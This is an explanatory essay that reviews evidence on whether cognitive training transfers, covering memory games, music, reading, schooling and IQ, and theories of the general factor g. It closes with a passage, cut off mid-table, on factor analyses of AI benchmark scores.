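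Their main conclusion doesn't depend on correcting for publication bias, however. The row for active control groups has no such correction, and far transfer there is already 0.03 or 0.04. When Sala and colleagues simply pooled all 134 samples that had active control groups, the average was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the top of that range is about one IQ point.

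The more important limitation is that all these results come from tests taken immediately after training. Too few experiments had followed people for longer.

Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near transfer from memory training reflects an increase in working memory itself. Tests of working memory resemble the training games, so people may just be learning tricks that suit this kind of task. If their working memory had grown, one would expect them to reason better too, and they don't. This inference assumes that working memory helps cause good reasoning. If the two are correlated for some other reason, training could increase working memory without improving reasoning.

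### Could the averages hide a programme that works?

Many researchers object to averaging such different programmes together, since one kind of training might work even if most do not. In a 2019 article, 48 researchers in the field assume that each programme has its own effects. Gobet and Sala, who write in *Cognitive training* that "far-transfer effects do not exist", reply that this assumption is a hypothesis to test and that the second-order meta-analysis counts against it.

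An example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter shows how easily chance can look like a pattern. A computer generated the results of 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. It used one true correlation of 0.33 and random samples with an average size of 40, and it assigned the studies to large or small organisations at random. The correlations still ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 were statistically significant. The link was significant in 83% of the studies in large organisations and 50% of those in small ones, a difference that would be easy to explain even though it arose by chance.

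Gobet and Sala think that researchers in cognitive training have been explaining noise. If no training works, about one experiment in twenty will still appear to succeed by chance, and someone can always find a feature that sets it apart. This makes it hard to learn from the successes, but it doesn't show that every success is noise. The studies they pooled were mostly small, tested people immediately after training and lasted a few weeks or months, so they provide little evidence about longer programmes or benefits that take time to appear.

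### Arithmetic at work and at school

Laboratory games are artificial, and few people play them for long. Children who sell goods in Indian markets get far more practice at arithmetic, and the skill matters to their families. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,436 such children in Kolkata and Delhi for *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*. Nearly all did complex calculations well at work, and they could also solve made-up problems about market sales. Yet children who are good at market arithmetic struggle when schools present mathematics in abstract symbols, according to Shaastra's *Mind the math gap*.

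School arithmetic was just as hard to carry over to the market. Schoolchildren who didn't work were more accurate than working children on simple abstract problems. But when Banerjee and colleagues gave both groups a market problem, only 1% of the schoolchildren solved it, compared with more than a third of the working children. The schoolchildren relied on slow written methods and had trouble combining different operations.

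This was a survey, not an experiment, so the two groups of children no doubt differed in many ways besides their practice. But if one group had simply been more able or better taught, it should have done better on both kinds of problem. Instead, each group was better at the kind it had practised. Adding up a bill and adding up a column of figures are mathematically the same task, so the result is further evidence that an outside observer can misjudge what two tasks have in common. It also suggests that years of practice are not enough to produce transfer.

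### Is music an exception?

The evidence is mixed, and music lessons are one of the most disputed cases. In 2020 Sala and Gobet pooled 54 studies of music training in almost 7,000 children aged 3 to 16. The average benefit for other mental and academic skills was 0.18 standard deviations. In studies with active control groups, it was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and argued that some of these comparisons were unfair. In several studies, the active control group had practised the sounds that make up words, and the researchers then tested everyone on the same skill. That is near transfer for the control group but far transfer for the musicians, so equal results don't show that the music lessons had no effect.

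Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 results of this kind, and the overall average rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Like Sala and colleagues in 2019, they then left out studies that had not tested the children beforehand. After they also removed seven results with an outsized influence, the average rose to 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.33), and the type of control group no longer made a significant difference.

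The objection to the comparisons is good, but the figure of 0.23 is inconclusive because it averages all the remaining studies, including many in which the control group did nothing. When few studies have active control groups, a test can easily miss a difference between the two types. Bigand and Tillmann also looked at the 21 results separately and found that the musicians did 0.13 worse than the control groups, not a significant difference. They suggest that music lessons might compete with direct language training. But the confidence interval ran from −0.35 to 0.10, so the musicians could also have been well behind.

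The dispute shows how much the estimates depend on small decisions about which results to count. For one study of young children, a rival meta-analysis included six benefits, from 0.37 to 0.78, while Sala and Gobet included one, of 0.19. For another study, which had found no effect of music lessons, Sala and Gobet included 26 results and the rival meta-analysis included ten. Bigand and Tillmann conclude that music lessons probably have a small benefit, and that new trials with fairer comparisons are needed to find out whether the lessons cause it. Music is only one of the programmes in the second-order meta-analysis, so the results for memory training would stand even if Bigand and Tillmann are right.

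### Gains that grow after the training ends

A more direct challenge comes from a large trial of memory training, reported in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children’s Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024). The trial followed 572 children, most of them aged 6 or 7, in 31 first-grade classes in the German city of Mainz. In 15 randomly chosen classes, the children spent about half an hour of each school day on computerised memory exercises for five weeks. The other 16 classes had normal lessons, mostly in mathematics and German. The children took tests about a month, six months and a little over a year after the training.

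Eight of the ten exercises involved remembering shapes and positions, and the children's memory for these improved by 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations and stayed better throughout. A month after the training, there was no significant benefit for any of the school subjects or for reasoning. If Berger and colleagues had stopped testing then, the trial would have looked like another failure. But the children's advantage in geometry grew from 0.17 standard deviations at one month to 0.24 at six months and 0.38 after a year. On a children's version of the Raven's reasoning test, a benefit of 0.24 appeared at six months and was still there at the end. After a year, the trained children were also better by 0.33 at holding back an automatic response.

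Three years after the training, Berger and colleagues asked the parents which secondary school their child would attend. The trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the *Gymnasium*, the advanced track that leads to university. Among the untrained children, 86% of those whose mothers had a degree chose this track, compared with 54% of those whose mothers did not. The training effect was half the size of that gap, which is very large for 25 short sessions, and Berger and colleagues write that the size of the wider benefits surprised them.

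One possible explanation is that skills build on one another. A child who can keep a shape in mind gets a little more out of every geometry lesson, and a year of lessons turns a small advantage into a larger one. On this account, memory training helps with geometry indirectly, by improving learning, so its effects can't show up until the child has had time to learn something. Since whole classes trained together, teachers may also have covered material faster, or the children may have helped one another.

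There are several reasons for caution. The benefit for reasoning is statistically significant under one of Berger and colleagues' corrections for the number of tests, but not under a stricter grouping. Only 393 families reported their choice of school, although the share was about the same in both groups. A more cautious calculation gives an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 29 percentage points for the effect on school choice. The children didn't know they were in an experiment, and they missed 25 ordinary lessons to do the training, so the comparison is in some ways demanding. But they also got computers and extra attention, and Berger and colleagues cannot rule out that these played a part.

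Similar trials have had mixed results. In *Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (2014), Rode, Robson and colleagues gave third graders an average of 17 sessions of memory training during school and compared them with children in normal lessons. The 156 trained children got much better at the training task, but the wider benefits were very small and inconsistent. These children were older than those in Mainz, and Berger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies of this kind may have missed benefits because they lost track of too many children or stopped too soon. A more recent trial, *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, reports better impulse control and uneven gains across different kinds of mathematics, similar to Mainz, where geometry improved but arithmetic did not.

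### From reading to mathematics

Another success came from a much longer programme, the Model of Reading Engagement (MORE), which teaches young children to read through lessons in science and social studies. It aims to give them general frameworks into which they can fit new words and facts. *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) analyses a trial of MORE in the southeastern United States. Researchers randomly assigned 30 schools, with 2,870 participating pupils, either to start the programme in first grade or to carry on as usual. During the pandemic, all the pupils received the third-grade materials, so the trial compares three years of the programme with one.

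By the end of third grade, the pupils with three years of the programme were 0.13 standard deviations better at reading. More surprisingly, they were 0.14 standard deviations better at mathematics a year later, 14 months after the programme had ended. Both effects are small, but the benefit for mathematics was no weaker than the benefit for reading.

Gilbert and Kim estimated how much of the gain in mathematics came from better reading. They compared pupils with similar backgrounds and early test scores who had received the same programme. Among these pupils, those who were one standard deviation better at reading in third grade were 0.56 standard deviations better at mathematics in fourth grade. The programme raised reading by 0.13 standard deviations, so one would expect it to raise mathematics by 0.13 × 0.56, or about 0.07, through reading alone, which is half of the total gain in mathematics.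 They found that enjoyment of reading and social and emotional skills contributed almost nothing to the rest.

The figure of one half is less certain than the total because the schools were assigned at random but pupils' reading ability was not. Pupils who read well may also be good at mathematics for other reasons, such as general ability, and adjusting for first-grade scores can only partly correct for this.

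The mathematics test makes the explanation plausible. In one question, a cafeteria manager ordered 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, 879 more than on Thursday, and the child has to find how many the manager ordered on Thursday. A child who misreads "more than" will add instead of subtracting. The published versions of the test contain no pure arithmetic questions. Gilbert and Kim call this far transfer because reading and mathematics are different subjects, but Thorndike and Woodworth might have called it near transfer because reading is one of the elements of the test.

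Other studies that Gilbert and Kim review had similar results. In a trial by Fuchs and colleagues, teaching children to understand the structure of texts improved their reading by about one standard deviation and their solutions to word problems by about half a standard deviation. Another reading-based curriculum, evaluated without random assignment, showed no benefit for mathematics after one year but a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations after two.

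### Training in old age

The cognitive training trial with the longest follow-up is ACTIVE, which began in the United States in the late 1990s and enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 or older. Some had up to ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, and others had no training. The speed training teaches people to find things on a screen quickly and to handle increasingly complex tasks in less time, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026). Some participants also had a few booster sessions one and three years later.

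The early results were much like those of other trials. People mainly improved in the ability they had trained, and reported slight benefits in everyday activities (*Alzheimer’s disease prevention*). But in a 20-year follow-up, people who had received speed training and booster sessions were less likely to have been diagnosed with dementia (Coe and colleagues, 2026). Pease (2026) gives the reduction as 25% in *Decades later, brain training lowers dementia risk*. Training in memory or reasoning made no significant difference (ReachMD, *Speed-Focused Cognitive Training With Booster Sessions Linked to Lower Dementia Diagnoses*, 2026).

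If this result is right, a few hours of practice had an effect long afterwards on something very different from the trained task. But the result comes from one of several combinations of training and booster sessions, so it is more likely to be due to chance. The comparison group did no training, and the diagnoses came from insurance claims rather than the researchers' own tests. A lower risk of dementia also isn't the same as higher intelligence. The training might protect people from a disease, or help them cope with its early stages, without making healthy people better at anything except the trained task.

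### What separates the successes from the failures?

Young children may benefit more from training. After all the corrections, memory training improved other memory tasks by 0.49 standard deviations in typically developing children but only 0.14 in adults. The successful training in Mainz and in the MORE trial began in first grade. But being young can't be enough, because Sala and colleagues found no far transfer in children, at least immediately after training.

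The number of training hours seems to matter less than one might expect. The children in Mainz trained for about 12 hours, while Watrin and colleagues gave people 40 hours of training and found no clear benefit for reasoning. In both school programmes, the researchers waited before giving the final test, and the children had lessons every day in the meantime, so they had many chances to use what they had gained. The content of the training may matter too. MORE taught vocabulary, science and social studies over three years, which gives a child many more things to reuse than a memory game does.

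The clearest difference is whether the target task uses the trained skill. Children need to read to solve word problems. In Mainz, the benefits appeared in geometry and visual puzzles, where remembering shapes is more useful than in arithmetic. The common-elements theory would predict this pattern.

But a trained skill can be part of a task without being what holds people back. Adults use working memory when they reason, yet memory training has not made them better at reasoning. Perhaps the training improves only their skill at memory games, or perhaps most adults fail reasoning problems for other reasons, such as not finding the right rule. Reading lessons would probably do little to help a fluent reader with mathematics. So transfer may require training that improves a skill the new task needs and the learner lacks.

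Gobet and Sala's warning also applies to this explanation, which rests on a handful of trials and fits results that were already known, just as organisation size seemed to explain the invented data on job satisfaction. A better test would be to predict which subjects a programme will and will not improve, then follow the learners for at least a year.

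## If skills do not transfer, why do people's test scores correlate?

In the experiment by Thompson and colleagues, scores on the memory game and the reasoning test correlated, but practice at the game did not improve reasoning. These results conflict only if practice improves whatever makes the scores correlate. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what that is.

In 1904, Charles Spearman found that pupils' school test results correlated positively with one another and with estimates of their intelligence. He attributed each score to g, a general ability that contributes to every test, and s, a specific ability that contributes to only one (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021, *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*).

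This theory predicts the correlation between two tests from their g loadings, which are their correlations with g. If g is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between them must equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 must correlate at 0.48. According to *g, a Statistical Myth*, Spearman's first results came close to this pattern, but larger and more varied sets of tests did not. Two vocabulary tests, for example, may correlate more strongly than their g loadings imply, because both also depend on knowing words. An essay in Cato Unbound (2007) maintains that one dimension was never enough, even for Spearman.

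Psychologists responded by adding a level between g and the individual tests. In the hierarchy associated with John Carroll, the tests are at the bottom and broad abilities such as memory and processing speed are in the middle. The broad abilities correlate too, so g is at the top. *More Than “Just g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes how this hierarchy incorporates Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence, which depends much more on what a person already knows.

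### How much does g account for?

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that a general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, while de la Fuente and colleagues give a range of about 25% to 50%. The figure depends on the tests, the people and the method of calculation. De la Fuente and colleagues analysed seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first principal component accounted for 35.8% of the variance, but a common factor accounted for only 26.5%. The component's figure is higher because it also includes some of the variation specific to individual tests.

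Even if the higher estimates are right, a person's abilities can be quite uneven. If g accounts for half the variance in scores on a test, the test's g loading is about 0.7, since 0.7² is 0.49. Among people who are one standard deviation above average on g, about one in six still score below average on the test.

Different sets of tests can produce very similar g factors, so g is not just a product of one company's choice of questions. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (Dalliard, 2013) describes a study of twins who grew up apart. The twins and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three separately designed batteries, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive. When Wendy Johnson and colleagues estimated g from each battery in 2004, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable. A later study of five batteries had a similar result.

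### A summary or a cause?

A common factor can be a consequence of the scores, like an average mark at school, or a cause of them. Statisticians call the first kind "formative" and the second "reflective". *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that most psychologists treat g as reflective, that is, as a measure of a real attribute that makes people do better or worse on tests.

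Physical fitness shows why the distinction matters. *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (Dynomight, 2021) looks at data on college students who took a range of physical tests, including pull-ups and grip strength. Most of the results correlated positively and none correlated negatively. It makes sense to call some of these students fitter than others, but it doesn't follow that a single quantity in their bodies determines how well they run, balance and lift.

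Shalizi makes the same objection to g, since a general factor appears no matter what causes the correlations. He also claims that the correlations are positive partly because of how psychologists choose tests. They judge a new intelligence test by whether it correlates with existing ones, so a test of an unrelated ability would never count as an intelligence test.

Dalliard replies that many psychologists have tried to build tests of independent abilities and failed. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine separate abilities. All 29 tests in the battery nonetheless correlated positively. When Carroll reanalysed the scores, g accounted for 59% of the variance that the tests shared, more than the other nine factors put together. The tasks that Jean Piaget devised to study how children's thinking develops are another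 example, since Piaget had no interest in ranking children. In a study of 150 children, 27 such tasks had a strong general factor, and overall scores on them correlated highly with IQ. (The study included an unusually large number of children with mild intellectual disabilities, which inflates the correlations.)

Dalliard is a firm supporter of g, but these are good reasons to think that the correlations are real and not an accident of test design. They don't rebut Shalizi's main objection, which is that real correlations can have many causes. There are at least four accounts of what those causes might be.

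### One cause or many small ones?

The simplest explanation is that some property of the whole brain affects everything it does. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, suggested that this property is mental speed or efficiency. He compared two abilities to two electric motors that run off the same battery. The motors have no parts in common, but both slow down as the battery runs down. If some people have stronger batteries than others, people with one fast motor will tend to have a second.

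On this account, anything that raises g improves scores on every test in proportion to the test's g loading. A one-standard-deviation rise in g would raise scores by 0.8 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8, and by 0.3 on a test with a loading of 0.3. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* accordingly describes the benefits of a higher g as transferring across tasks. If practice at a memory game doesn't transfer, then it improves one specific ability and leaves g unchanged.

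Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that test scores can correlate without a single general ability behind them. Thomson supposed that the mind has a large number of small components, or "bonds", and that each test draws on some of them. In this model, two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same bonds. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) quotes a passage in which Thomson lists genes, pieces of information, practised skills and "little habits of thought" among the things that affect how well someone does a task.

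To see how this works, suppose that there are N components, that they are independent of one another, and that each varies between people with a variance of 1. One test adds up a random fraction p₁ of the components and another adds up a random fraction p₂. On average they share p₁p₂N components, and this number is also the covariance of the two scores. The variances of the scores are p₁N and p₂N. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

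r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If there are 100 components and each test draws on a random half of them, two tests share about 25 and correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component of ten such tests would account for about 55% of the variance, as in the earlier example. But hardly any component would be general, because the chance that all ten tests draw on a particular one is only 1 in 1,024.

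Shalizi ran a more elaborate simulation with 11 tests, a thousand simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor described 48% of the variance, and the results passed a standard statistical check of whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations. Real intelligence tests fail that check, so this version of the model fits a single g better than real test results do. Shalizi offers it as a counterexample and does not claim that it describes the mind realistically.

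Thomson's model can also explain the agreement between batteries, which Dalliard presents as evidence against it. If all the tests draw at random from the same pool of components, a test shares as many components with a test in another battery as with one in its own. Factor analysis will then find the same g in both batteries. The g factors would differ only if each battery drew on its own part of the pool.

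### What training would do in Thomson's model

Two of the tests, A and B, each draw on half of 100 components. A score on either test is the sum of 50 independent components, so its standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07. If practice at A raises each of A's components by 0.1, the score on A rises by 5 points, or 0.71 standard deviations. B uses 25 of the same components, so the score on B rises by 2.5 points, or 0.35 standard deviations. The following table compares this with other possible effects of practice.

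| What practice improves | Gain on A, in standard deviations | Gain on B, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 components behind A, by 0.1 each | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Only the 25 that A shares with B, by 0.1 each | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Only the 25 that A does not share with B, by 0.1 each | 0.35 | 0 |
| A trick worth 5 points on A that uses none of the 100 components | 0.71 | 0 |

The correlation between A and B is about 0.5 in every row, because a gain that is the same for everyone doesn't change who does better than whom. We therefore can't work out from the correlation which row describes a training programme, but we can from a training experiment.

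If memory games worked as in the first row, the people Thompson and colleagues trained should have gained about half as many standard deviations in reasoning as they did in the game. Their reasoning scores didn't rise at all. The bottom two rows fit this result better, and S.F.'s trick of hearing digits as race times belongs in the last one. Tasks may still share components, but failed far transfer suggests that practice builds skill at the particular task without improving those components.

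### Can evidence decide between one cause and many?

Correlations alone can't show whether Thomson's model or Spearman's is correct. *Measuring mental capacity* finds that a modern version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, even though the two imply very different things about how the brain works.

Jensen, whom Dalliard quotes, offers other evidence against Thomson. Brain damage can severely impair one ability and spare another that usually correlates highly with it. If the abilities overlapped, damage to the shared components should harm both, so the result is easier to explain if they are separate, like motors running on one battery. Jensen also points out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to have a lot in common, but they correlate less with each other than vocabulary does with copying patterns with blocks.

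These are good objections to the idea that each component is a piece of brain tissue, but Thomson didn't insist on that. He allowed that some components might be inherited and others the result of education. Two abilities could correlate because the same schooling or the same genes helped both to develop, even if they now use different parts of the brain. This flexibility protects Thomson's account from Jensen's examples, but it also makes the account hard to test.

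Genetic evidence has the same difficulty. De la Fuente and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in their seven tests, ranging from 9% for reaction time to 95% for a test in which people join a trail of points. Many genetic variants evidently affect several abilities at once. But if Thomson's components are partly inherited, tests that share components will also share genetic influences.

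Tredoux objects more fundamentally that Thomson's model assumes the general ability it is meant to do without. A component that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so a large pool of them is just g divided into parts. Dalliard similarly compares g with height, which is a sum of the lengths of many bones but still puts people in a single order. Both are right that Thomson's model allows us to rank people by their general ability. But someone who wants to raise that ability may have to make a hundred separate improvements if it consists of a hundred independent components, and only one if it is a single thing.

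### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that scores correlate because abilities help one another develop. A child with a large vocabulary understands more in lessons, and what the child learns there makes it easier to pick up new words. According to Sarraf and colleagues, g in this model is only an index of how the abilities have developed together and has no causal role.

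A simple version has two abilities, x₁ and x₂. Each would reach a certain level by itself, K₁ or K₂, and each gets some help from the other. If the strength of the help is 0.2, the abilities eventually settle at

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁

Suppose that K₁ and K₂ are independent and vary equally between people. By the two equations, x₁ and x₂ will still correlate at 0.38. If training then raises someone's K₁ by 1, x₁ will be 1.04 higher and x₂ 0.21 higher once both abilities have settled again, so the second ability gains only a fifth as much as the first. In this example, anyone who expected the gains to match the correlation would expect almost twice as much transfer as there is.

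Mutualism also implies that transfer takes time, as it seems to have done in the Mainz trial, and that the training has to make a lasting difference. If it only pushes x₁ above the level that K₁ and x₂ can support, x₁ will fall back and any benefit to x₂ will be lost.

### Bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's idea that tests draw on overlapping sets of processes. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* notes that in Thomson's model every component has the same chance of being used. In process overlap theory, however, a few executive processes matter in nearly all tests. These processes control attention and working memory, for example by updating what a person has in mind or shutting out distractions. Other processes matter only for one kind of material, such as words or pictures.

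The theory also differs in how the processes combine. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for a weakness in one specific process with another from the same domain. For example, someone who doesn't know a word might work it out from the rest of the sentence. But a strong executive process can't make up for a weak one. Being excellent at ignoring noise won't make up for repeatedly losing track of the question. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* calls these general processes a bottleneck.

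As a rough illustration, suppose a puzzle requires two executive processes, which work 90% and 30% of the time. If they fail independently, the person solves the puzzle 27% of the time. Improving the stronger process by 10 percentage points raises this to 30%, while improving the weaker one by 10 points raises it to 36%. So training a process that many tests share should improve scores on many tests, but mainly for people whose scores are limited by that process.

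Failed memory training is harder to reconcile with process overlap theory than with the other accounts, because the theory specifies which processes most tests share, and memory games seem to exercise exactly those. A defender can reply that the games don't improve the processes and only teach people to play the games, as Sala and colleagues suspect. That may well be right, but defenders still need an example of training that does improve the processes.

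### Schooling raises scores on many tests

The best evidence that something can raise scores broadly comes from education. Children who are good at tests tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would be misleading. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies that deal with this problem in three ways, covering 42 datasets and 615,812 people in total.

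Some of the studies compared people who had similar test scores in childhood but then spent different amounts of time in education. Each extra year was associated with 1.2 more IQ points later in life. Other studies used changes in the law. In the 1960s, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, and some districts made the change sooner than others. Each additional year of school raised young men's scores on a military service test by about 3.7 points. The average across all the studies of this kind was 2.1 points. A third group of studies compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in their schooling. The average benefit in these studies was 5.2 points.

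Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found little sign of publication bias, and correcting for it only reduced the three averages to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2. The estimate from children near the cutoff is still the least useful for judging general ability. Those children were tested at about age ten, and many of the tests covered material that schools teach directly. They gained 6.2 points on such tests and 3.8 on others. None of the cutoff studies checked whether the benefit lasted into adulthood. The estimate from changes in the law is more informative, because those changes affected people whether or not they wanted more schooling, and the benefit was as large for people tested in old age as for young adults.

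The estimate from people with similar childhood scores is probably too high. A childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so among children with the same score, those who later go to university may have been slightly more able all along. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this in data on people born in Britain in 1970. It also corrected for the later test being too easy for many adults, who got full or nearly full marks, which hid differences between them. With both corrections, the estimated benefit of higher education fell from about 1 IQ point a year to 0.4.

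*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment. It estimated that each year of schooling raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, which is close to the figure from changes in the law. It also found that higher intelligence leads to more schooling.

So a year of school probably adds a point or two for most people, and perhaps more for young children. This is a small gain for hundreds of hours of lessons, but it is larger and much better established than the benefit of any memory game. In the studies of changes in the law, school improved reasoning, memory and speed as well as knowledge.

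### Do the gains come from g?

Schooling could raise scores on many tests through one general improvement or through many separate ones, since schools teach many things. Most of the studies Ritchie and Tucker-Drob collected looked at individual tests, so their results couldn't distinguish between the two.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied this question in 1,091 people born in Scotland in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and all took part in a follow-up at about age 70 that included ten varied tests. The study compared three statistical models, each adjusted for the childhood score. In the first, schooling affected the later tests only through g. In the second, it affected g and also some individual tests directly. In the third, it affected individual tests directly but not g.

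The model in which schooling had no effect on g fitted best. People with more schooling did better than expected on seven of the ten tests, especially on remembering the details of a story. They did no better on the other three, which involved holding numbers, letters or positions in mind. If schooling had raised g, all ten scores should have gone up in proportion to their g loadings. Spearman had guessed in 1927 that education affects specific abilities much more than g.

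The evidence is weaker than the conclusion implies. All three models fitted the data well, and in one alternative analysis the model without an effect on g fitted only slightly better than the one that combined general and specific effects. The researchers had only one childhood test, so they could not measure how each person's g had changed. Schooling could have raised g in youth by an amount that had faded by age 70. Still, seven separate improvements would be valuable even if none of them was general, because a person who reasons better, remembers more and works faster has broader abilities.

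Similar evidence comes from people who retake intelligence tests. Their scores usually rise, partly because they know what to expect. Dalliard cites a 2007 meta-analysis in which Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found a perfect negative correlation between these gains and g loadings, so scores improve least on the tests that measure g best. Dalliard concludes that people can train specific abilities but generally can't train g.

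A negative correlation between score gains and g loadings doesn't prove that g stayed the same, because it describes the pattern of the gains and not their size. Suppose three tests have g loadings of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and something raises a person's g by 5 IQ points, which adds 2, 3 and 4 points to the three scores. Familiarity with the questions adds another 4, 2 and 0. The total gains are 6, 5 and 4, which have a perfect negative correlation with the g loadings even though g has risen. There is no particular reason to think that taking a test twice makes anyone more intelligent, so Dalliard's reading is probably right in that case. But the same pattern can't by itself rule out a gain in g from something more substantial, such as years of school.

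The Flynn effect is the rise in average test scores from one generation to the next, about three IQ points a decade according to *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving*. Ritchie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the abilities that rose most tended to have lower g loadings, and they suggest that longer compulsory schooling may be part of the explanation. Sarraf and colleagues write that some reasoning tests are especially sensitive to the Flynn effect because they depend on rules and strategies that a culture can pass on.

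The rise extends beyond abstract puzzles. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* analysed 960 samples of people who had taken a test of crystallised intelligence between 1971 and 2007, and found an average gain of 2.3 points a decade. Whatever their cause, such gains need not affect the correlations that define g. If every school taught children how to solve Raven's puzzles, and every child improved by the same amount, that generation would score higher than its parents, but the correlations between its test scores would not change.

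## Do AI models' benchmark scores rise and fall together?

Researchers can apply the statistics behind g to AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI, as a mental test. They then calculate how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate across models. If models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at programming, law and biology, AI benchmark scores have a positive manifold too.

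They generally do. On standard benchmarks, nearly all the correlations between scores are positive, and one factor usually accounts for more of the variation than g does in people. As with people, we can't infer from these correlations whether making a model better at programming would make it better at law.

AI models are also an odd population to test. Many are modified copies of the same original, so they form a few groups of related models rather than a sample of independent ones. Companies know what the benchmarks are and try to do well on them. New models tend to beat old ones at almost everything, which is enough to make the scores correlate. Tables of scores also have large gaps, because few people run old benchmarks on new models or new benchmarks on old ones.

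### From three factors to one

An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. Using a rule that balances accuracy against simplicity, the researchers chose three factors, which they interpret as comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (17%) and language modelling, or predicting the next word in a text (31%). They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

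Models given extra training in following requests, called instruction tuning, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general factor. If 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, the sum of their standardised scores captures (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the total variance, and the first principal component captures at least that much. The three-factor model divides this shared variance among factors that correlate with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51. Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities has the same form, with correlated broad abilities below the general factor, g. The three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attribute to the small number of models.

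Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, later analysed a larger set of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those that arise by chance in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explained over half the variation in each.

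The newest data come from Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The snapshot has complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model running at a particular level of reasoning effort. All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance, though Zhu had expected that they might.

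Models' scores also rise and fall together in subjects without right and wrong answers. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measures creativity in six domains, including storytelling, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in scores across 83 models.

The choice of tests still matters a lot. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models the kind of cognitive tasks that psychologists give people. The first component explained only 39% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept two dimensions, but only one when it used 12 key scores instead. The correlation for working memory was 0.08 in models and 0.32 in people.

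Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar case. Across ten AI models, scores on a picture version of Raven's puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the weak correlation may well be due to chance. Still, a factor derived from exam questions and programming tasks may not cover everything that a test of human intelligence does.

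### Does one factor fit better than many?

The studies so far mostly looked for whatever factors the data suggested. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead specified six possible structures in advance and compared how well each fitted the data. The data were answers to individual questions by over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The questions came from six benchmarks covering areas such as competition mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions.

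The table gives two measures for each structure. Misfit is the gap between the correlations the structure implies and the real ones, so lower is better. Prediction is how well the structure separates right answers from wrong ones among answers the researchers held back. A prediction score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
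| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
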